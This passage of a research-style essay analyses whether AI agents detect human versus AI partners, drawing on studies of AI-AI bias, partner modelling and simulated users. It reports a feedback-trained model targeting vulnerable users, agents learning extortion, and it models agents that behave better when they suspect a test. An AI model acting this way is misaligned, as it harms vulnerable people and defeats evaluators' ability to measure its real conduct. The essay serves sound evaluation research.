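The models' apparent bias against humans may instead be a preference for better-written product descriptions. Yu (2025) argues in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that amateur writing may look less polished even when it contains the same information. Yu also suggests that the models may be reacting to superficial features of style, and that favouring effective communication isn't necessarily prejudice.

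Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that sellers often hire professionals to describe their products and that academics put a lot of work into abstracts. Their main defence is that they count as bias only the extent to which models choose AI text more often than people do. If GPT-4's product descriptions were simply better, the research assistants should have preferred them too, but the assistants chose them only 36% of the time.

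By this measure, the bias in favour of GPT-4's writing was 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. For GPT-3.5's writing it was 37, 11 and −1. The product result is hard to explain by quality alone, unless the models noticed merit that people missed. The other results are much less certain, since only six people judged each kind of item and Laurito and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The two film summaries could also have differed in content as well as style, because the models wrote theirs from just a title and a year, whereas for products they worked from a list of facts taken from the human description.

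Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be responding to "stylistic regularities" in AI text. They still consider this a fault, because a description's style is not evidence of the product's quality, and people who write without AI lose out either way. The company's agent could disadvantage people by responding to style alone, which would matter to them as much as deliberate discrimination. But the remedy would differ, because hiding a partner's type wouldn't help, while putting all messages into the same style might.

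### A shared taste, or loyalty to one's own writing?

An agent might also favour text it recognises as its own, which would matter if the company's machine partners ran on the same model as its agent. According to Long and Teplica, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Among models with extra training, those better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

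Laurito and colleagues' data allow a test of this, because the same five models did all the writing and all the choosing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, divided the share of cases in which a model chose an AI text into four parts:

share = overall average + appeal of the writer + chooser's liking for AI text + own-model premium.

The last part is a premium that applies only when a model judges its own writing. Żatuchin estimated it at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain it, he reshuffled which chooser counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The method would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely, but the method could have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

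For comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. The models seem to prefer AI writing in general, and any additional preference for their own is far smaller. Żatuchin discloses that this question bears on the business of his company, which measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can check his results against the public data. The results apply only to these five models, none newer than 2024.

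Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. Żatuchin cites two studies, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, which found that models could not consistently recognise their own writing. He also cites Yang and colleagues, who had 20 models judge pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. In another study he cites, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so much of it came from style. Chae and colleagues found that labelling an answer as the judge's own could change its score, whoever had written it.

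A preference for models from the same family may be a more reliable effect. Several studies cited by Żatuchin find that judges score models from their own family 3 to 12 points higher, as when one version of GPT judges another. Laurito and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only pair from the same developer. If the company's agent and its machine partners share a developer, though, family style could also produce a gap without any belief about humans.

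### The missing experiment

In the label experiments, agents are told whether their co-player is human or artificial, and researchers measure whether their behaviour changes. Reverse Turing tests instead measure whether agents can infer this from evidence. Laurito and colleagues tested how such evidence affects models' behaviour, but did not measure what the models believed. No study found so far covers evidence, belief and behaviour in one game, where an unlabelled co-player gives itself away, the agent notices without being asked, and its play changes as a result.

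The closest evidence may be some remarks by Sonnet 4 in Long and Teplica's first experiment. Its reasoning mentioned a "human" 53 times over 35 rounds, although it was never told that a person was playing. Mostly it meant whoever was sending the prompts. In one case, without being asked to consider the question, it concluded that it was facing another AI, which might think about strategy differently from a human player. It based this on the name "Claude Sonnet 4" and not on the opponent's play, and Long and Teplica don't report whether Sonnet 4's contributions changed in that round.

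Combining an agent's accuracy in a conversation test with its preference in a label experiment gives only a rough estimate of how differently it would treat humans and agents when it has to infer which it is playing. With 71% balanced accuracy, the estimate for Opus 4.6 on single conversations, and the 2.5-point difference between supposed humans and agents in Wang and colleagues' one-for-one task, the formula predicts a treatment gap of about 1.1 points. But the two figures come from different models on different tasks, and the formula assumes that an agent acts on its own guess just as it acts on a label. That assumption may fail, because a model told "your partner is human" sees that statement each time it decides, while a model that has to infer this from its partner's messages may not change its play on a vague suspicion.

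## When does training reward an agent for telling the two apart?

Training rewards an agent for telling humans from AIs when the action that earns the most reward with a human differs from the one that earns the most with an AI, and the agent guesses right often enough for acting on its guesses to increase its reward. An agent can learn to do this without being hostile to people or having any preference about what its co-player is. For example, an agent that gives people plain explanations and sends other software structured data does a better job if it identifies its co-player correctly, and people benefit too.

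### People and GPT-5 settle on different words

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game in which partners do best by developing a shared vocabulary. Both partners see the same ten tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometrical shapes. One describes a marked figure and the other tries to pick it out. They find out whether the choice was right, then swap roles. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks of ten, with each figure marked once per block.

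Each pair was two people, a person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, and they kept 109 participants in the analysis. The table shows how each kind of pair changed between the start and end of the game. Word overlap measures how much of a description's wording matches the pair's previous description of the same figure, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

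| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure at the end |

The copies of GPT-5 didn't interpret each other's descriptions especially well at first, but they reached 86% accuracy by the second block. Their descriptions stayed long and mostly geometric, and only 5% relied on analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% for pairs of people. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 did much worse than both of the other groups, even though people could form conventions with other people and GPT-5 could form them with copies of itself.

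In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Descriptions in its games with people were then about as short as those in games between two people, but accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. The prompt did more to disguise GPT-5 than to help it coordinate, as 59% of its partners took it for a human, up from 12% without the prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways.

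This doesn't prove that GPT-5 would gain by detecting people. In a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt also reached very high accuracy. If the short, analogical style works at least as well with everyone, GPT-5 can always use it without knowing who its partner is. Detection would help only if people and GPT-5 still needed different descriptions, perhaps because a figure looks like a dancer to one and a bird to the other.

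GPT-5's "own kind" here also meant an identical copy, so GPT-5 might not do as well with another company's model. Jones and colleagues cite a conflicting result by Zeng and colleagues, whose AI pairs became less accurate over the rounds. Zeng and colleagues used pictures of baskets and had the same partner give the descriptions throughout.

The card game Hanabi gives an agent a clearer reason to tell people from AIs. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints, so they rely on conventions about what each hint means. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses more than 147,000 games from a website whose players share a family of conventions. Two AIs that train only with each other need not develop the same ones. The paper reports that even policies first trained to imitate the human players became weak, incompatible with people, or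 both, when further training didn't penalise them for drifting from human play.

### What is detection worth?

Suppose that humans follow convention A 80% of the time and AIs follow convention B 80% of the time. The agent earns 1 point whenever its choice matches its co-player's. If half of its co-players are human, an agent that ignores their type earns 0.50 points per round on average, whichever convention it picks. An agent that detects type with 75% accuracy earns

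0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65.

A perfect detector earns 0.80.

If 90% of co-players are human, an agent that always picks A earns 0.74. The agent with 75% accuracy still earns 0.65 if it acts on its guesses, so it would do better to ignore them. An agent that correctly identifies a share c of its co-players earns 0.20 + 0.60c, which is more than 0.74 only if c is above 90%. Even perfect detection adds just 0.06 points here, compared with 0.30 when the two types are equally common. Training therefore rewards detection most when the agent meets a balanced mix.

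The reward also depends on which kind of mistake the agent makes. Suppose half of AIs admit to being AIs when asked, and the agent classifies every other co-player as human. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, but when 90% of co-players are human, it classifies 95% of all co-players correctly and earns 0.77.

In this game, a wrong guess costs as much as a right one gains, but other games have different stakes. An agent profits from switching to an action that suits humans when

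P(human) × gain if human > P(AI) × loss if AI.

If a trick gains an agent 5 extra points against a person and loses it 1 point against an AI, using the trick raises the agent's average score whenever the chance that the co-player is human exceeds one in six. The agent may therefore learn to use the trick even when it only weakly suspects that the co-player is human.

### How memory turns early moves into evidence

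Nobody has to label the co-players or reward the agent for guessing what they are. The agent only needs a varied mix of co-players and some memory. A policy with memory updates an internal state each round,

new state = f(old state, latest observation),

and uses that state to choose its next move. Suppose the company trains such a policy on the convention game, with 50 rounds per partner and equal numbers of humans and AIs. At first, its choices hardly depend on what its partner did earlier. But some small changes to the network make it more likely to choose A after its partner has chosen A. These changes earn more points, because a partner who chose A is more likely to be human and to choose A again, so training strengthens them.

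Although the reward includes no explicit reference to humans, over many games the agent's internal state can become a running tally of the evidence that approximates Bayes' rule. If moves are independent once the partner's type is fixed, going by the majority of three moves identifies the type 90% of the time and earns about 0.74 points per round. Five moves give 94% accuracy and about 0.77 points. A policy that can't remember or observe earlier moves stays at 0.50 points per round.

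Researchers have studied for years how an agent can infer what kind of co-player it has. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with teammates it hasn't trained or coordinated with. *RecBayes* (2025) divides this problem into identifying teams the agent already knows and adapting to those it doesn't. A survey, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), similarly separates detecting an opponent's policy from learning the best response to it. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used neural networks to learn whatever representation of an opponent increased the agent's reward.

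In this literature, a "type" can be any pattern of behaviour, such as being a fast cook or an aggressive opponent. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) describes a network with memory that learns similar representations for teammates who behave alike, without being given their true types.

### An agent that learned what its partner was good at

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to play *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Each agent was rewarded for making soup, not for judging its partner. The partners were programs that prepared ingredients and served soup at different speeds. The agent couldn't see these speeds directly, but it could decide which job its partner did.

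A probe trained to read the partner's speeds from the agent's internal state did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as the game went on. In later tests, a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients was replaced halfway through the game by one who was fast at serving. The agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and soup production recovered.

In another version, the agent saw only its own square of the kitchen and couldn't see its partner. The partners varied in how often they acted at random. Agents that had trained with varied partners made an average of 9.43 soups per game with new partners. Agents that had trained with a single partner made 5.8, and agents without memory made 1.08.

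These differences probably overstate the value of judging a partner's ability. An agent that sees only one square needs memory just to keep track of the kitchen, and practice with varied partners may make an agent more robust even if it can't tell them apart. The partner swap is better evidence, because the kitchen stayed the same and only the partner's abilities changed.

When Mon-Williams and colleagues took away the agent's control over its partner's job, its internal state contained much less information about the partner's speeds. The agent learned most about its partners when it could use what it learned. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, found a similar limit in a game where two players compete for food and can see only part of the map. An agent that predicted where its opponent was heading did 0.31 to 0.52 goals better than one without predictions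 when the opponent was unfamiliar and also looking for food. The advantage disappeared when the opponent chased the agent, because the opponent's destination was then obvious.

But a higher score doesn't prove that an agent is using its inferences. On the map with plentiful food, Petran and Edelkamp's agent kept the advantage it gained in training even after they blanked out its predictions. Part of the benefit came from more stable training.

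In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar agent with people. They trained it to play *Overcooked* with programs saved early, midway and late in their own training, so its partners ranged from clumsy to expert. A probe could identify a partner's stage from the agent's memory, again more accurately as the game went on. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but used the other pot if its partner was less skilled, to make sure at least one soup got finished.

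The agent then played with 73 people, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than agents from five other training methods. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same probe to these games, the people the probe classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, though the match was only approximate. The agent had never trained with a human, so it was placing people on a skill scale learned entirely from software.

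### Does the agent need a category for "human"?

These agents learned how their partners played, which can make it unnecessary to know a partner's type. If every partner in the convention game sticks to one convention, the agent can copy the partner's first move in every later round, so knowing whether the partner is human helps only in the first round. AIs also differ from one another. Some of Zhang and colleagues' software partners preferred to go round the kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the agent couldn't have predicted a partner's direction just from knowing that the partner was an AI.

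A category such as "human" is more useful when it helps the agent predict behaviour it hasn't seen yet. In the tangram game, a purely analogical description was about 14 times as common between people as between copies of GPT-5. An agent that hears one can infer that its partner is probably human and guess how that partner will describe the nine other figures. With the humanlike prompt, 53% of GPT-5's descriptions were analogical, so the ratio falls to about 1.3.

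A language-model agent that negotiates, writes code and chats meets many more situations than a policy that plays one game, so it probably has more use for distinguishing humans from AIs. Because it has already learned something about how people and chatbots write, reinforcement learning would only have to connect that distinction to the agent's actions.

### Helping people and exploiting them

Adapting to a human co-player is benign if it leaves the person at least as well off as they would be with an agent that treats humans and AIs alike. It is exploitative if the agent gains at the person's expense. Which of these happens depends on the reward and the rules of the game. The same mechanism can produce both, because in each case the agent infers how its co-player will behave and picks the action that brings it the most reward.

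In the company agent's fifty-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 1 point when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. The machines play tit-for-tat and the people always cooperate, much as GPT-5.2 and many of its human partners did in *Playing Against the Machine*.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's points against a machine | Agent's points against a person | Person's points |
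|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always defect | 2 | 100 | −50 |

If the company rewards the agent for its own points, training favours cooperating with machines and defecting against people. If it rewards the agent for both players' combined points, cooperating with everyone is best, because a round of exploitation produces 1 point in total and a round of cooperation produces 2. Even with the same memory and evidence, the agent would have no reason to detect people in the second case.

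In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents of this kind played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs. Half of the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random, and the agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with other learners and to exploit fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat by defecting often.

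The researchers also froze an agent that adapted well to its opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means steering an adaptable opponent into cooperating while taking an unfair share of the points. With one training method, it earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation. At these payoffs, its opponent can't have averaged more than 0.5. No people took part, but the result suggests that an agent could exploit a person's willingness to adapt to it.

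When Weis and colleagues gave the agents information about their opponents at the start of each game, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other instead of cooperating. Their explanation is that agents that must adapt during a game can influence one another, which pushes them towards cooperation. Telling an agent what type of co-player it faces can therefore change what it learns, so an experiment that provides this information may not show how an agent would behave if it had learned to infer the type itself.

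An agent can learn to exploit people even when its reward is meant to reflect their interests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, where the model acted as a therapist, most users rewarded sound advice, but some approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with the rest.

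This model distinguished some simulated humans from others, rather than humans from AIs, but the incentive is the same. In the convention game, a group that makes up 2% of co-players isn't worth detecting unless the agent is right more than 98% of the time. The therapist had strong clues because it could read a description of each user, and in the main experiment the descriptions implied that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on it. Williams and colleagues report that the model still learned to target vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

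Preventing an agent from telling its co-players apart would stop this kind of targeting, but it would also stop the agent from adapting to help them. Zhang and colleagues' agent could finish a soup for a struggling partner only because it could tell that the partner was struggling.

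## How does detection distort a test that uses stand-ins for humans?

Suppose the company wants to measure how differently its agent treats people and machines before customers use it. The cheapest test runs the agent many times with human stand-ins and many times with ordinary AI co-players, then compares the averages. If the agent cooperates in 48% of rounds with the stand-ins and 44% with the AIs, the company would report a gap of 4 percentage points in people's favour. But if the agent believes the stand-ins are machines, it will respond to them as machines, and the real gap could be several times larger. Running more games would make the company more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

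### What takes the human's place

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues built stand-ins for human players from recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified *Overcooked*. They trained two programs to imitate the players, each on different recordings. Agents could practise with one imitator, while the other took the person's place in the test. This stopped an agent from doing well just by learning one imitator's quirks, though two programs trained the same way could still share faults that people don't have.

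Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games that DeepMind released in 2021, tests how agents cope with co-players they did not encounter in training. Those co-players are also trained programs and are not meant to imitate people.

Language models now often stand in for humans, especially in tests of software products. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes several such systems. In SimUser, one language-model agent plays the user and another plays the mobile app. UXAgent has simulated users carry out tasks on web pages, and AgentA/B uses them to compare two versions of an interface. According to the paper, these methods still lack grounding in data from diverse real people.

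In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent must follow the firm's policies and make the right changes to a database. A program then checks the result. Researchers can give the same instructions to a person, so τ-bench is convenient for testing how realistic simulated users are.

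### How far simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons of simulated and real users in conversation were still scarce. The largest comparison described here is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was always the agent serving them. The table shows how people's messages differed from those of GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

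| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its overall similarity to people. The overall score averages four scores for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds, and one for how the simulator rates the agent afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models specially trained for role-play or imitating users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

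A high similarity score wouldn't guarantee that a simulator could pass for a person. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates),

which gives GPT-4o 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. A simulator that matched people perfectly on nine features and never wrote a short message would average 90, but an agent needs only one revealing feature to catch it. The scores also compare averages across whole groups, so a simulator could do well even if all its customers sounded alike.

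The method used earlier for cooperation rates gives a rough estimate of how quickly an agent could identify GPT-4o from its messages. Each message provides about 0.31 nats of evidence from politeness and 0.30 from length. If these clues were independent, an agent that knew the rates and started at even odds would typically be 95% sure after about five messages. It would take longer in practice, because long messages have more room for a "please" and someone who is polite once tends to stay polite.

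Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found smaller differences. They ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of messages and people in 19.9%. This difference provides only about 0.10 nats of evidence per message, so reaching the same confidence would take about 30 messages. Simulated customers also asked questions in 18.8% of messages, compared with 9.8% for people. But their messages had a similar number of words, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators are too wordy. Different simulators, participants or ways of counting could explain this. Two groups can also have similar average lengths even if only one of them mixes short messages with long ones.

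Changing the simulator's instructions can help, but not reliably. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought their results closer to those of some groups of people. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Across 50 tasks, some features moved towards the human rates, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in both experiments were also following instructions rather than trying to return something they had bought, so real customers may write differently again. Neither experiment measured whether the agent thought its customer was human, so the results show that clues exist but not that the agent used them.

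### Different customers get different results

Unrealistic stand-ins can spoil the company's test even if its agent never considers what they are. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did. They tended to give all the necessary details at the start and rarely got angry, which made them easier to serve. If the company measured treatment by completed tasks, its stand-ins could overstate the agent's performance with people by 14 percentage points.

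The result also depends on which model is the stand-in. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Upgrading the stand-in could therefore change the company's treatment gap by about 9 points.

A test with simulated customers can get an agent's average success rate nearly right and still be far off on particular groups of tasks. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. On the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans, and on those where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The difference in the first group may be partly luck, because Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks by those same five runs,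 and the agent might well have succeeded on a sixth attempt at a task it had failed five times.

Asking the stand-ins how well the agent treated them wouldn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants in the larger experiment, its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale.

### What the test measures

To see what detection adds, set these differences in behaviour aside and assume that the agent's treatment of a co-player depends only on what it believes the co-player is. As before, h is how well it treats co-players it believes to be human, and a how well it treats those it believes to be AIs. Let q be the probability that it believes a co-player from a given group is human. On average, that group then receives

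q × h + (1 − q) × a = a + q × (h − a).

Subtracting the AIs' average from the stand-ins' gives the gap that the test reports. Subtracting it from real people's average gives the gap in use:

gap in the test = (q for stand-ins − q for AIs) × (h − a)

gap in use = (q for people − q for AIs) × (h − a).

(The bracket in the second line equals 2b − 1 in the earlier formula, where b is the agent's balanced accuracy.)

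Suppose the agent cooperates 40 percentage points more with co-players it believes to be human, so h − a is 0.4. It judges 90% of people, 20% of stand-ins and 10% of AIs to be human. The test measures a gap in cooperation between stand-ins and AIs of (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.04, while the gap between people and AIs in actual use is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.32. The table shows the cooperation rates behind these figures, and the rates for an agent with the opposite preference.

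| Co-player | Taken for human | Cooperation if the agent favours people (80% against 40%) | Cooperation if it favours machines (40% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 76% | 44% |
| Stand-ins | 20% | 48% | 72% |
| AIs | 10% | 44% | 76% |

The agent that favours machines is the more worrying one. The company would see it cooperate in 72% of rounds with stand-ins and 76% with AIs, and might conclude that it treats people almost as well as machines. With the company's customers, it would cooperate in only 44% of rounds.

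The test finds an eighth of the real gap in both cases, and it would find an eighth however strong the preference was, because h − a appears in both formulas. Subtracting the gap in use from the gap in the test gives

error = (q for stand-ins − q for people) × (h − a).

Here the error is −0.7 × 0.4 = −0.28. The AI co-players cancel out as long as they are the same kind in the test as in use, so the company can't fix this error by running more games with them. The error disappears if the agent has no preference, or if it judges stand-ins to be human exactly as often as it does real people, even if it is bad at recognising people.

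The test can also exaggerate the gap. An agent that trained with stand-ins labelled "human" might learn to recognise the stand-ins rather than people. If it classified 90% of stand-ins, 50% of people and 10% of AIs as human, the test would show a gap of 0.32, but the gap in use would be 0.16.

A single q for people hides differences between them. If the agent recognised four people in five every time and the fifth only half the time, q would still be 0.9 on average. But with h − a at 0.4, people in the less recognisable group would get 20 points less cooperation than everyone else. A single kind of stand-in can't reveal this. Seshadri and colleagues found something similar in ordinary service. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers' results were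 also further from those of the second group, missing by 20.3 points on average instead of 11.7. (This is a difference in success rates, and nothing suggests that the agent mistook anyone for a machine.)

The preference may also change during a game. In the points-sharing experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents increasingly favoured their own group as the trials went on when the outsiders were openly agents, but treated the two groups more alike when they believed the outsiders were human. A short test could therefore underestimate h − a even with perfect stand-ins.

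### When the agent takes the machines for people

The AI co-players can ruin the test as well. Suppose the company hires real people but tells its AI co-players to act human, perhaps so that everybody chats in the same style. The language-model judges in Paris took 88% of people for human but also 97% of AIs posing as human, by Qubit's counts. If the company's agent made the same mistakes and had the same preference of 0.4 for people, the test would report

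(0.88 − 0.97) × 0.4 = −0.036.

In this test, an agent that strongly favours people would appear to favour machines very slightly. The test hardly measures the agent's preference, because the agent treats nearly every co-player as a person. If AIs in use don't pose as human and the agent takes only 10% of them for people, the real gap between how it treats people and AIs is (0.88 − 0.10) × 0.4, or about 0.31.

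The result is much the same for an agent that adjusts its treatment of a co-player in proportion to how likely it thinks the co-player is to be human. In *When machines judge humanness*, the judges' average probability of being human was 0.78 for people and 0.88 for AIs, a gap of −0.04.

The same disguised AIs would have made good stand-ins for people, although their disguise defeats the purpose when they represent machines. If the company compared them with undisguised AIs, it would measure (0.97 − 0.10) × 0.4, or about 0.35, which is close to the real value of 0.31.

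A more perceptive agent may also mistake the stand-ins for people. Hager and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 can be used to estimate how often, assuming that its impressions of people, AIs with personas and AIs without personas all lie on one scale. If ELIZA is left out and the cutoff for judging a co-player human is set midway between people and AIs without personas, Opus would take about 88% of people, 80% of AIs with personas and 12% of AIs without personas for human. With a preference of 0.4, a test that used AIs with personas as stand-ins would measure a gap of about 0.27 when the real gap was 0.30.

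So the 20% in the first example is only an illustration, and a carefully disguised stand-in may do much better. But those personas only had to pass as human in a short chat. The simulated customers in τ-bench have a task to complete and a more recognisable style, and a stand-in in a fifty-round Prisoner's Dilemma would also have to make moves like a person's. No measurement of q was found for either kind of stand-in.

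### No intention to deceive

An agent can produce these misleading results without trying to hide anything. In the first example, it follows the same rule in the test and in use, cooperating in 80% of rounds with co-players it believes to be human and 40% with the rest. The results differ because the test contains no people and the agent usually recognizes its co-players as artificial. In the example based on the Paris rates, the agent mistakes AIs for people.

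This conditioning is innocent in that the agent isn't responding to the test. The reason for its preference may also be harmless, or even admirable. An agent with the norm that Wang and colleagues propose, which applies only when it believes a person is present, would have no reason to apply that norm to software pretending to be a customer. It would look less considerate in the company's test than it would be with people, and if the company trusted the result, it might try to correct a fault the agent doesn't have.

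Gaming the test is different. An agent games a test if it behaves better because it suspects that somebody is testing it. Let t be the probability that it suspects a test, and suppose that it then treats everyone equally well. If suspicion is equally likely with stand-ins and AIs,

gap in the test = (1 − t) × (q for stand-ins − q for AIs) × (h − a).

Suppose the agent that favours machines suspects a test half the time and, when it does, cooperates with everyone in 90% of rounds. The company would see it cooperate in 81% of rounds with stand-ins and 83% with AIs. The gap has halved again, and the agent appears to treat both groups well. If it did not suspect a test in actual use, it would still cooperate with customers in 44% of rounds.

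If the agent responds only to whether its co-player seems human, the company can get the right answer by hiring people or by using stand-ins that pass for human as often as people do. But if the agent suspects a test half the time, whoever is playing, either method would find only half the real gap. When it suspects a test, the agent reacts to the situation rather than the co-player, so it is on its best behaviour even with a person.

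Suspicion can even create a gap when the agent has no preference between humans and AIs. Suppose it normally cooperates in 50% of rounds, and in 90% when it suspects a test, whoever its co-player is. If awkward stand-ins make it suspicious in 60% of games and AIs do so in 40%, it would cooperate in 74% of rounds with stand-ins and 66% with AIs. The company would conclude that the agent favours people by 8 percentage points, but the difference would come entirely from how often the agent suspected a test.

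An agent that suspects a test may behave worse because no real person can be harmed, without intending to mislead the testers. But if unconvincing human stand-ins cause that suspicion, the agent's worse behavior toward them could look just like a bias against people.

### If the agent can't tell, can it discriminate?

The company might reply that this doesn't matter if its agent is bad at detection. If q is the same for people and machines when the agent is in use, the gap is zero, no matter how strong the agent's preference is.

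That argument is valid, but the company's test can't establish its premise. An agent that fails to distinguish stand-ins from AIs may still distinguish people from AIs. In the first example, the agent's balanced accuracy was 55% when distinguishing stand-ins from AIs but 90% when distinguishing people from AIs. Similarly, an agent that fails to catch AIs that pose as human, like those in Paris, may still catch AIs that don't.

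The agent may also learn a co-player's type from information outside the conversation. A customer might log in to an account with a name, a delivery address and ten years of orders, while another firm's purchasing bot connects through a separate interface for software. The company might also tell the agent in its instructions that it is serving members of the public. A test that leaves this information out, or gives the stand-ins and the AIs the same invented accounts, removes evidence that the agent will have when deployed.

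Some developers may supply this information on purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the software running an agent should keep protected records that determine whether its safeguards for humans apply, and check them at the start of each interaction. They want to stop anyone from persuading the agent that a real person is a machine. An agent with such a record wouldn't need to detect whether its co-player is human, so its behaviour would depend only on its preference.

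Suppose that something outside the conversation reveals the co-player's type in a share r of interactions, and that the agent relies on the conversation in the rest. Then

gap in use = [r + (1 − r) × (q for people − q for AIs)] × (h − a).

With the Paris rates and a preference of 0.4, the gap is −0.04 when r is 0, meaning that account details or labels never reveal whether the co-player is human. The gap is 0.18 if they reveal this in half of all interactions, and the full 0.4 if they always do. An agent that is very poor at detecting humans in conversation can therefore still treat humans and AIs very differently once it is in use.

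Context can change the agent's judgment without settling the question, because it changes the prior odds. Suppose only 1 trader in 20 in a marketplace is human, and a person writes messages that a human is 5 times as likely as an AI to write. That person would still seem more likely to be a machine. The values of q in the company's test therefore may not apply elsewhere, even to the same people writing the same messages.

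The company's reply works best for a setting like an anonymous online game, where players have no accounts, the software gives the agent no labels, and bots and people look alike to it. An agent with a strong preference may treat both groups the same there, but only because it can't tell them apart. It could start treating them differently as soon as the company added player profiles or replaced the agent's model with one that was better at recognising people.

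## How can a test measure detection and limit its effect?

A test that contains only software can't show how the company's agent treats people, so at least part of the test needs real people. The company also needs to vary what it tells the agent about a co-player separately from what the co-player is. Two true types (human and AI) and three labels ("human", "AI" and none) make six conditions.

### Crossing type with label

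Here are invented figures for how often an agent cooperates in each condition.

| True co-player | Labelled human | Labelled AI | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| AIs | 80% | 60% | 64% |

Changing the label from "AI" to "human" adds 20 points, whether the co-player is a person or an AI. With the label held fixed, AI co-players get 10 points more than human ones. That difference comes from how the co-players behave, as it would with an agent that plays tit-for-tat.

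Without labels, people get 2 points more than AIs. If the agent were ignoring type, people should have got 10 points less than AIs because of how they play. The agent must have picked up something about who was human, and this raised people's scores by 12 points relative to AIs. The 2-point gap alone therefore understates how much the agent distinguishes between them.

The company can also estimate q, the share of each group that the agent takes for human:

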